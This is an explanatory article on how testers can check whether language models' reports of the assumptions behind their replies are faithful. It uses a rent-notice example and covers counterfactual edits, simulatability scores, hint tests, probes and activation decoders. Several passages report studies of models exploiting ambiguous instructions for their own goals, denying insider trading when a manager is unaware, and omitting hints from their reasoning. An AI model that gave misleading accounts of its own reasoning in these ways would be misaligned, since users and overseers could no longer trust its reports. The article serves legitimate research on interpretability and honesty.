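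This is weak evidence that the models knew what had influenced them. In seven of the eight question-model pairs where the false figure had a clear effect, the model's typical answer was that figure, so the influence was visible in the text. The stricter wording also came with a stricter scoring rule, and when the researcher rescored a sample of 60 responses with the earlier rule, the models no longer named the figure more often where it had mattered. The study covers two related models, and only AI systems reviewed it. The difference between "could" and "did" is still large enough to take seriously. A tester who wants a report on the rent question should ask "Which country did your answer assume?", because "Which country might someone assume here?" tests general knowledge.

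In both versions, the prompt already asked for a list when the model gave its estimate, which may explain why the false figures had less effect than when the model only had to estimate. The false figures shifted the typical answer by 15% or more for 13.3% of the combinations without the request, 8.3% when the list came first and 6.7% when it came last. Asking about assumptions in a separate message, after the reply is complete, is therefore safer.

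### In the same conversation

Asking for the report later in the same conversation leaves the reply in view, and models rely on it heavily. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and respond only with "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and no run could contain a choice of its own. Asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

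Shkolnikov also let the software pick an option at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and added the result to the conversation. The models' later answers followed that option in about 99% of cases, and their explanations justified it. Once a choice was in the text, these models could report it very reliably and give reasons for it that had played no part in making it. The report on the Form 4A reply could have come about in the same way.

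Models can also accept a false description of their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 15 models picked the better of two texts and explained why, and the researcher then congratulated them on picking the other one. Nine models almost never went along, but the other six did in 4% to 33% of cases. When the first turn contained only the letter of the chosen text and no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead, while six still caught nearly every error. Some models apparently check a claim about themselves against their earlier reasoning, and do badly when there is little of it. In a parallel experiment, Wu's 50 human participants noticed only 9% of the swaps.

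A tester should therefore avoid questions like "Why did you assume Scotland?", especially after a reply as brief as "about three months". Any hint of disapproval is worse. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its own earlier answer when it could see it, but hardly did so when told that another model had written the answer. A model asked for a report in the same conversation may thus defend its reply instead of describing how it produced it.

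### In separate conversations

Asking in a new conversation keeps the model from seeing its earlier reply, so it can't infer from that reply which reading it assumed. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023), the closest early test of models' reports about their readings, used this design. It gave models short number sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, 7, 11, 15 could continue with 19 if each term is four more than the last, or with 15 if the rule is to multiply successive whole numbers by 3 and then set the last two binary digits of each result to 1.

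The model saw a number sequence in one conversation and gave the next number. In another conversation, it saw the same sequence and gave the rule as a line of code. Both prompts listed the eight possible types of rule and included worked examples. The next number corresponds to a reply that follows one reading of a vague instruction, and the rule corresponds to the model's report of that reading. Bartsch and colleagues counted the two as consistent if the rule produced the whole sequence, including the number the model had given.

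| Model | Consistent | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The chance figures are the rates at which the answers would agree if each model chose at random among the valid ones, given its accuracy on sequences with a single solution. Agreement was far higher than chance and rose with the models' ability. It stayed high when the instructions told the models to choose at random between possible rules.

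The models' judgments of their own consistency were inaccurate. Bartsch and colleagues showed each model its rule and its continuation and asked whether they matched. The two weaker models answered yes too often, while GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, greatly underestimated its own consistency. The models also considered more than one answer. Text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities the researchers could see, nearly always ranked the other correct continuations above the incorrect ones it considered. When asked to list every valid answer, the models found at most 41% of the possible continuations and 49% of the possible rules.

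The high agreement doesn't show that a model remembered a choice, because neither conversation contained anything from the other. A model that prefers simple addition in both will agree with itself every time. If a model follows reading *k* with probability pₖ and, in a separate conversation, reports it with probability qₖ, then

expected agreement = Σₖ pₖ qₖ

If 80% of replies to the rent question follow American law and the rest are general, a model that always reports "the United States" in a new conversation will match 80% of its replies. A model whose reports vary in the same proportions as its replies will match 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In both cases, the reports use no information about the particular reply. Separate conversations therefore measure whether the model has a stable default reading and can state it, which is useful for predicting what it will do. Bartsch and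 colleagues also had the models give their most probable output each time, which makes agreement more likely, and they warn that results on number sequences may not carry over to ordinary language.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly. The closest successor, *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), tested six models on 49 names with more than one meaning, such as Apple. The models had to give a fact that applied to only one meaning, such as a founding year. They chose the right meaning 85% of the time when it was the one they generally preferred and 75% when it wasn't. The researchers then asked each model afresh whether the facts it had given were correct, and no model confirmed all of them. For example, GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that as the correct date.

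These failures concern facts, so they don't directly measure reports of readings. But they show that a simple yes-or-no question can lead a model to contradict itself even when its knowledge hasn't changed. More recently, *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models for agreement between separate conversations.

### Open questions and lists of options

An open question, such as "What did you assume in your answer?", leaves the model to work out which gaps it filled. Giving it a list of countries reveals that the country was one of those gaps. Bartsch and colleagues' models were given all the types of rule, so they never had to discover that a sequence was ambiguous, as a model given only the rent question must do with that question.

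Cheng and colleagues used both formats. In the open version, models described three possible pictures of the user and gave each a probability. For a question about the deadline for an MPhil degree in Hong Kong, Qwen-7B suggested a student (0.6), an educational adviser (0.3) and someone with a general interest (0.1). This is a plausible report about audience. On a sample of 90 prompts, people rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's assumptions 4.3 out of 5 on average. But the raters were judging what the user probably wanted, not whether a reply had followed the stated assumption. Cheng and colleagues also don't claim that the statements describe the model's internal beliefs.

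In the fixed version, models scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as how much the user wanted information or emotional support. Scores are easier to compare across thousands of prompts, but the model has to score every scale, even those that made no difference to its reply. For the same reason, a list of countries needs a "none of the above" option, as the judge's list did.

For the rent question, the tester can ask the open question first and then give the list, with its items in a different order each time. If the model reports the country only when given the list, it can recognise the assumption but doesn't produce it in answer to the open question. Giving the list alone in some trials shows whether answering the open question first affects the model's choice from the list.

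### Scoring the reports

Suppose the tester goes back to the 20 invented runs of the bare rent question, in which 16 replies followed American law and 4 were general. After each reply, they ask which country, if any, the reply assumed. The model answers "the United States" after 9 of the American replies and 1 of the general ones. After the other 10 replies, it answers that it assumed no particular country.

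| Reply | Reports the United States | Reports no particular country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| General | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The report matches the reply in 9 + 3 = 12 of the 20 runs, or 60%. Always reporting "the United States" would match in 16, or 80%. By this measure, someone who already knows the model's default would be right more often by assuming it than by relying on the model's reports.

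Overall agreement favours the constant rule because most of the replies are American. If the tester instead averages the success rates for the two types of reply, the model scores 66% (56% on the American replies and 75% on the general ones), and the constant rule scores 50% (100% and 0%). So the reports may contain some information about individual runs. But reports with no connection to the replies would match them at least this well about 29% of the time, so twenty runs are too few to tell.

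The two kinds of error also have different consequences, which a single agreement figure doesn't show. In seven runs, the model denied an assumption that the reply clearly contained, and a tenant in Leeds who believed the denial might rely on the wrong law. In one run, it reported an assumption for which the reply gave no evidence.

A better test includes more runs in which the model departs from its default. In the invented runs where the user had mentioned buses in Leeds, only 3 of the 20 replies were American. Over both sets, the constant rule would match 19 of 40. Even a high score need not reflect self-knowledge, because the labels came from a judge who only read the replies and who, in this example, scores 20 out of 20 by definition.

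### Reports that change when nothing else does

A report should stay the same if the tester changes something irrelevant to the reading. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, applied this idea to models' reports about their own condition. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated their discomfort on a scale from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the model to a neutral condition, although it did nothing for the task.

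After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A status check with a neutral description had less effect in all four models. When the tool had the soothing description but gave a plainer response, ratings fell by 1.29 points. Szeider then told the models to ignore such language and report only on the task's progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still gave lower ratings after using the tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it altogether.

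The models may have written whatever suited the description, or the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported correctly, much as a placebo can really reduce pain. Szeider's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the discomfort ratings it collected can't be checked against a visible answer.

Reports of readings are easier to test in this way, because the tester can also see whether the reading changed. In some runs, the tester could add the message "Jurisdiction check complete" after the reply, though no check took place. The reply already exists, so the message can't have affected it. If the model reports more often in these runs that it considered the user's country, the message is shaping the report. In tests that insert a hint before the answer, the hint may change the answer too.

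### Mistaken reports and insincere ones

A model can understand what the user meant and still follow another reading because it suits a different goal. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to comply with the user while keeping as many of their own possessions as they could. The user then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials. But when asked in a separate multiple-choice question whether the user wanted one item or more than one, it always correctly chose more than one.

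A tester who wants to know which reading a reply followed has to ask "Which reading did your answer follow?" rather than "What did the user mean?" The two questions can have different correct answers. In this case, a correct answer about what the user meant would have given the wrong reading for most of the replies.

A model can exploit a loophole and still state the ambiguity openly. In one trial, Llama-3.1-70B wrote that "some" was ambiguous and that it would take the smallest possible amount so that it could keep more pencils. In a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out both readings and argued for the one that gave it more points. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin caution that such reasoning may not accurately describe what drove the choice. They didn't ask the models to explain themselves to the user afterwards, so the experiment shows a motive for a misleading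 report but doesn't test whether models give one.

A false report can have several innocent causes. The model may have misread its own reply or made up a plausible reason. Random sampling can also produce a false statement to which the model gave a lower probability than the truth. Shkolnikov found this when he asked models simple questions about a record they could see. Where the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models generally gave the true answer a higher probability. To call a report insincere, we need evidence that the model favours the false account because it would mislead someone.

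Shkolnikov looked for such evidence by having models play a trader who had acted on inside information and then had to say whether they had received any. He varied whether the manager reading the answer already knew. On average, Gemma's preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The difference depended strongly on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. The prompt supplied the role and the situation, so the results don't show that the models had a deceptive aim of their own.

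The same comparison would work for the rent question. Suppose a letting agency's system prompt tells the model to favour short notice periods, and the model gives a tenant in Leeds the Californian figure of 30 days. The tester asks which country's law the answer used, telling the model in half the runs that the tenant already knows and in the rest that they don't. If the model wrongly says "England" equally often in both cases, it is probably making a mistake. If it does so mainly when told the tenant doesn't know, the false report depends on whether it could mislead the tenant, and asking the model to recheck its answer is unlikely to fix it.

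## Testing the report by changing the instruction

A tester can check a reported assumption with a *counterfactual test*, which means changing one thing in the prompt and running the model again to see whether the output changes. Suppose a model answers the rent question with American rules and then reports that it assumed the user lives in the United States. If that is right, adding "in the United States" to the question should not change the answer, but adding "in Scotland" should.

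The table shows what each pattern of results suggests about the report "I assumed American law".

| Adding "in the United States" | Adding "in Scotland" | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Change to Scottish law | The results fit the report |
| No change | No change | The country made no difference to the answer, or the model ignored the additions |
| Change to American law | Change to Scottish law | The report is wrong, because the reply was general or followed some other country's law |
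| Change to American law | No change | The report is wrong, because the reply already followed Scottish law |

Naming the United States is more informative than naming Scotland. Almost any reply will change when the user names Scotland, even a general one that assumed no country, so the change shows only that the model uses a country when given one. If the reply stays the same when the user names the United States, the original reply already fitted American law.

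The same additions can test whether a model's denial is true. A model that assumed no country should give more specific replies when the user names one. In the earlier invented runs, the model denied having assumed a country after seven replies that clearly followed American law. If adding "in the United States" doesn't change replies like these, the denial is probably false.

### How large a change counts

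A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one changed answer proves little. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies models that operate a computer for a user, therefore compares repeated runs of the original instruction with repeated runs of a clarified version. A tester can do the same with the rent question. The numbers below are invented, and the first row shows the same 20 runs as before.

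| Question | American replies | Scottish replies | General replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first asked | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| With "in the United States" | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| With "in Scotland" | 1 | 18 | 1 |

The American share rises from 80% to 95% with the first addition and falls to 5% with the second. If the true share is 80%, two batches of 20 runs of the same question will usually differ by less than about 25 percentage points, so the 15-point rise could be chance but the 75-point fall could not. A simple way to see how much the share varies by chance is to run the unchanged question in a second batch of 20.

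In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as changing the model's behaviour only if the rate of that behaviour moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference only if it moves by at most 15. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code returns. The code had a parameter called "max" that wasn't the true maximum. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A report by the model that the names had misled it would have passed this test.

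A tester can also remove the randomness by having the model pick its most probable token at every step. The test then covers only the reply produced this way, while users normally receive sampled replies. With either method, the tester can't replay a particular reply with only the instruction changed, because a new prompt changes the token probabilities at every step. A counterfactual test therefore checks a report against what the model tends to do with the changed prompt.

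### Whether reports mention what matters

With many prompts, a tester can measure whether reports name the assumptions that affect the answers and leave out the ones that don't. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, developed such a measure for explanations of simple decisions and tested 75 models on three datasets that require common sense. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the questions, kept the 5% of edited questions that sounded most natural, and had each model answer and explain again in a fresh conversation.

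In one of these tasks, the model labels whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen 2.5 72B was given a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. It labeled "An older man is outdoors" as neither. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model changed its label to "follows", with a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

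Siegel and colleagues record two things about each inserted word. *Influence* is 1 if the word changes the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Mention* is 1 if the explanation contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Their measure, the Phi-CCT (short for phi-correlational counterfactual test), is the correlation between the two over all the insertions:

Phi-CCT = corr(influence, mention)

A value of 1 means that the explanations mention exactly the words that mattered, and 0 means that mention and influence are unrelated.

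The tester has to adapt both definitions for vague instructions. An assumption influences the answer if the answer changes when the instruction specifies something different, and the model mentions the assumption if it names it in its report on the original instruction. Suppose a tester checks 100 assumptions across many instructions, with the following invented results.

| Assumption | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
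|---|---|---|---|
| Influences the answer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Doesn't influence the answer | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

For a table with two rows and two columns, the correlation is

Phi-CCT = (30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

The reports are informative but far from reliable. They leave out a quarter of the assumptions that mattered and include a third of those that didn't.

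The model mentions 30 of the 40 influential assumptions, or 75%. This percentage is simpler than Phi-CCT, but a model could score 100% by listing every assumption it could think of. Siegel and colleagues prove that this strategy can't raise Phi-CCT above 0 when a model's mentions have no connection to influence.

The correlation is also flawed, because it depends on how often the tester's changes affect the answer. Suppose only 4 of the 100 assumptions influenced the answer, and the model named 3 of those 4 and 32 of the other 96, the same rates as before. The Phi-CCT would fall from 0.41 to 0.17, although the model's reports would be just as good. Inserting random words rarely changes the answer, and on one dataset only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's. When influence is this rare, the correlation heavily penalises unnecessary mentions, so the model's shorter explanations appeared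 more faithful than its longer ones. A tester should therefore report the two mention rates, 75% and 33% in the example above, alongside the correlation.

Siegel and colleagues also devised a score that avoids this problem. They asked for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive, and measured how well the mentions separated influential words from the rest across all the lengths. Within each family of models, the larger ones scored higher. But they point out that on common-sense tasks, a plausible explanation probably doesn't conflict with a faithful one if the model is accurate. A default reading might create such a conflict, since "I assumed you were American" can sound careless to a user in Britain.

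Matching words would also be too crude a way to check reports of readings. "I didn't assume you were in the United States" contains the name of the country but denies the assumption, so a person or a judge model would have to read each report.

### Whether the report helps someone predict the model

Another way to judge a report is by its *simulatability*, or how well it helps a reader predict what the model will do on altered inputs. Suppose a model answers the rent question with "about three months", and a reader has to guess what it would answer if the user said the increase was 5%. The answer would stay at three months if the model had assumed a private tenancy in Scotland, but drop to 30 days if it had assumed a large increase in California. With a faithful report, the reader could tell which answer to expect.

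*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 models. The researchers took seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and turned each record into a question with two possible answers. For example, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its decision. The researchers then found another record in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Five other models, the predictors, guessed how the first model would answer the question about the second record. They guessed once after seeing only the original question and answer, and once after also seeing the explanation.

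Mayne and colleagues call their measure the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to about 82.1%. That is 9.6 of the 27.5 percentage points available, or an NSG of about 35%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the predictors on average.

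The table gives results for six of the models on 7,000 pairs of questions. The last column shows how often all five predictors guessed wrong after seeing an explanation. Mayne and colleagues first called this "egregious" unfaithfulness and later "highly misleading" unfaithfulness.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
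| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models scored lowest, but above a modest size, larger models did not consistently score higher. Even perfect explanations wouldn't score 100% if a model's answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues used repeated runs to estimate the highest possible score, which was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. For both models, randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between their scores and 100%.

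The NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where the explanations of every Gemma 3 model made predictions less accurate overall. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, though someone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would not swerve.

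When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled the predictors more often when the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, but not in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues take this to mean that the explanations usually mislead because models have difficulty putting their criteria into words, not because they are hiding a bias. The same could be true of a model that doesn't mention the country it assumed by default.

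An explanation can be helpful without drawing on self-knowledge. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations achieved an NSG of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. The gap was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, at 35.0% compared with 33.2%. Across all five families, the substitutes achieved between 88% and 95% of the NSG of the models' own explanations.

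Any capable reader could have written most of what makes these explanations useful, just as the housing adviser could infer England from Form 4A. The remaining advantage was consistent, and hidden reasoning that only the original model could see doesn't seem to fully explain it, because the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and had an advantage too. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may be introspecting, or may have learned facts about themselves in training.

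The size of the gain also depends on who is predicting. Explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the two strongest predictors and by 11 or 12 for the other three. Without explanations, the predictors expected the answer to change too often, in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that explanations helped both people and model judges, but in that study they corrected the opposite tendency, to repeat the model's original answer. The benefit there varied with how the researchers constructed the altered questions. An NSG from one set of questions and predictors is therefore hard to compare with an NSG from another.

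Mayne and colleagues tested this measure on choices between two answers, and they regard free text as an open problem. A tester who applies it to readings can partly avoid this problem by having the predictor guess a single fact, such as whether the notice period will change. The predictor may also lack the knowledge to apply a faithful report. In the 5% example, it may guess wrongly if it doesn't know that California's notice period depends on the size of the increase.

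### Hint tests and why Anthropic dropped them

The best-known tests of self-explanation add something to the prompt that could change the model's answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. As Mayne and colleagues describe it, the tester adds a cue to a question, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its explanation doesn't mention the cue, the explanation is unfaithful.

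In April 2025, Anthropic used this method on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. When the hint included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer on average, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

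Anthropic listed several limitations of this experiment. The scenarios were contrived, and the questions were multiple choice and easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. A model might find it harder to omit the real cause on a task it could solve only by reasoning in writing.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported that the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether reasoning is faithful. Its best earlier tests relied on subtle misbehaviour, such as following a planted hint, which Anthropic no longer regularly saw in recent models. If a model ignores the hint, the tester has nothing to check its explanation against. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem.

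Newer models still follow some hints, though less often when the hint points to a wrong answer, so the signal has weakened but not disappeared. Anthropic had not shown that its models had become honest about hints. It expected Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be reasonably faithful, but it based this on reading transcripts from training and safety tests.

Some researchers think that hint tests set the wrong standard. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that most safety analyses may not need reasoning to be faithful in every case. It treats a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) as a scratchpad for memory and planning, which can be informative on a hard task because the model needs it. This argument doesn't apply to a report that a user requests after the reply, because the model didn't need that report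 to produce the reply.

### Objections to testing by altering prompts

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma or asking the model to explain itself, may also change its answer. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model responded to the meaning of the edit.

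Repeated runs deal with the first problem. For the second, a tester can make a control edit that shouldn't matter, such as adding "I was just wondering" to the rent question. If the control changes the country in the reply as often as "in Scotland" does, the test shows nothing about the assumption. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of variation, so these objections are mainly reasons to add controls rather than reject the tests.

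They also object to tests that remove the words an explanation cites. A model may give the same answer without those words because it relies on its own knowledge. For example, models sometimes still predict whether a review is positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling. But as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged answer can count as evidence against the explanation, because it cited words the model didn't need.

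Unnatural edits can also make a model refuse to answer, and synthetic text may contain patterns that the model exploits. Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by using real records. The rent question is less affected than most because real users write "in Scotland".

Many tests also treat each part of the input as if it affected the answer independently, but the parts can interact. In the rent example, specifying a council tenancy shortens the notice period in Scotland from three months to four weeks, but the same words might not change an answer about California. A tester who changes only the tenancy can't interpret the result without also knowing the country. It helps to test some pairs of changes together, as Mayne and colleagues do when they compare records that differ in two features.

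With these precautions, the tests can support conclusions about a model's reports in general, but they can't show that a particular report is accurate. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure, which is an average and may not be enough where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

### A cause that is missing from the prompt

Reliance on the model's own knowledge is a special case in Herrewijnen and colleagues' paper, but it is the normal case for a vague instruction, because a default reading comes from training. This makes a default much harder to test than a hint. The tester can delete a hint from the prompt, and if the answer then goes back to what it was, the hint had an effect. A default, such as an assumed country, isn't in the prompt, so the tester can only add text, and the added text may itself create the effect.

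Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, where they train models on a score related to the Phi-CCT. They separate the text that the tester inserts from everything else that shapes an answer, including the model's own tendencies. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the tester inserts the word "secretly" before "stays late", the model might say that Jordan wants to take credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy.

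The test doesn't reveal what tendency led the model to first think that Jordan was being helpful. Cheah and colleagues don't need to know, because they only check whether the model discloses the effect of the inserted word. But a user who asks what the model assumed about a vague instruction wants to know about that tendency.

Adding words to the instruction can therefore make a false report appear true. Suppose the model wrote "30 days" only because that period is common in contracts, but reports that it assumed California. Adding "in California" leaves the answer at 30 days for a small rent increase, and adding "in Scotland" changes it to three months. Both results fit the report, although California played no part in the original answer.

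Conversely, the reply can change even though the report was correct. A model may assume the user means the United States, report that assumption, and give a simple answer based on American rules. When the user adds "in the United States" to the instruction, the model may take this as a request for detail and compare the rules in several states.

This difference limits what hint tests can show about reports of readings. A model that admits to using a hint can quote it from the prompt, but a model that has assumed a country has no such sentence to quote. Results on hints may not even apply to other kinds of causes within the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved performance by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

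A tester can reduce the problem by adding a detail that affects the answer differently under different readings, without naming any of those readings. The 5% increase does this for "about three months" because it should change the answer only if the model had assumed California. The detail could still make the model reconsider which country to assume, but it doesn't supply one.

Some defaults also depend on clues in the prompt. If the user wrote "apartment" or gave the rent in dollars, the tester can replace the word or remove the currency and see whether the American replies become less frequent. Because the clue is in the prompt, this works like a hint test and shows whether the clue led the model to assume the United States.

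When there is no clue, the tester can look for the same default in other prompts. Karvonen and colleagues investigated a model that had replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB, a programming language. The model also plotted sine waves in other MATLAB prompts, but never when the language was R or JavaScript, which suggested a habit connected with MATLAB. Likewise, if a model gives American rules for deposits, repairs and eviction whenever the user names no country, its American answer about rent is less likely to have been a coincidence.

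All these tests require the tester to think of the relevant assumption first. *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath) avoids this by starting from the explanation. The model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation, then answers them, and the new outputs are compared with the original one. If they differ, the explanation left out something that affected the output. For the report "I assumed you rent privately in England", the model might write one question from a tenant and another from a landlord. Different answers would show that the report had left out who the answer was for.

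Nguyen and colleagues found that models' explanations were generally insufficient by this standard, and that larger and better-performing models didn't do better. They also proved that the same explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, a report that mentions only England may be sufficient if every user is a private tenant, but not if some are landlords.

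The tester could instead ask the model which change to the instruction would have altered its answer, and then try that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) suggests keeping this request simple. When the prompt told models to identify the important words before editing them, their edits were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful to the models' behaviour.

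Each of these methods changes the model's input. To test an assumption without changing the wording of the instruction, the tester has to change the model's activations instead.

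## Looking for the reading inside the model

If a model answers the rent question with American rules, its activations may contain some trace of the United States even though nobody mentioned the country. A tester can look for this trace with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, or with a *decoder*, a language model that answers questions about the activations. The tester can then alter the activations, which is called *steering*, and see whether the reply changes. These methods require access to the activations, so outside researchers mostly work with models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama.

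### Training a probe

The activations for one token at one layer form a long list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe multiplies every entry by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(England) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for examples labelled "England" and low for the rest.

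To build such a probe, a tester could collect vague questions about deposits, repairs and eviction, some preceded by a clue like the message about buses in Leeds. They would label each reply by the law it followed, save the activations from the last token before the reply, and set some questions aside to test the probe. If they used clarified versions instead, the probe might learn only to detect the words "in England", which a vague instruction doesn't contain.

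The tester can also apply the probe at every token of a reply. If the probe's probability for England is low at the end of the question and rises only around "two months", the model probably began to assume England while writing the reply.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model write conversations in which the user had a given attribute. They ended each conversation with the start of a chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the Llama model's activations at the last token of that message. The best probes classified 94% to 98% of the held-out test conversations correctly.

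The added message is a problem for our purposes because it prompts the model to work out the user's age whether or not the reply depends on it. But Chen and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the user's message, without the addition, and these were right 91% to 96% of the time. The invented users were probably easier to classify than real ones, since a model told to play an elderly user is likely to give many clues.

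Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present. After the message about Leeds, a probe might detect England in the activations of a model that goes on to give American rules.

### Asking a decoder

A decoder can answer many different questions about a model's activations, whereas a probe covers only the property it was built for. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the decoder method and called it LatentQA. The tester saves the activations of the model under study while it processes a conversation, substitutes them for some of the decoder's own activations, and asks the decoder a question such as "What country does the assistant think the user lives in?" Researchers train the decoder by adjusting it until its answers match the known ones.

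Choi and colleagues used revealed beliefs as the known answers. Their training data covered 80 user attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values, and they set six attributes aside for testing. Two other models wrote questions and answers about each case, producing about 490,000 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. The information about the user was in the system prompt, but the decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it had to recover what the model had carried over from the system prompt.

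They also tested the decoder on gender in real conversations, where the clues are subtler. It identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. Its answers matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. The 73% figure is the relevant one for checking a report, because a model can be wrong about a user and still act on its mistake. A probe trained on users' actual gender predicted the revealed belief less accurately than the decoder did.

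With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder identified users' actual gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% when the model was asked an open question and 6% when it was asked a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. But they also point out that it is more controversial for a model to state a user's gender than a user's country. On a test set covering country, occupation and religion, decoders that had not trained on the held-out attributes did worse than an open question to the 8B model. A decoder may therefore have little or no advantage for the rent question.

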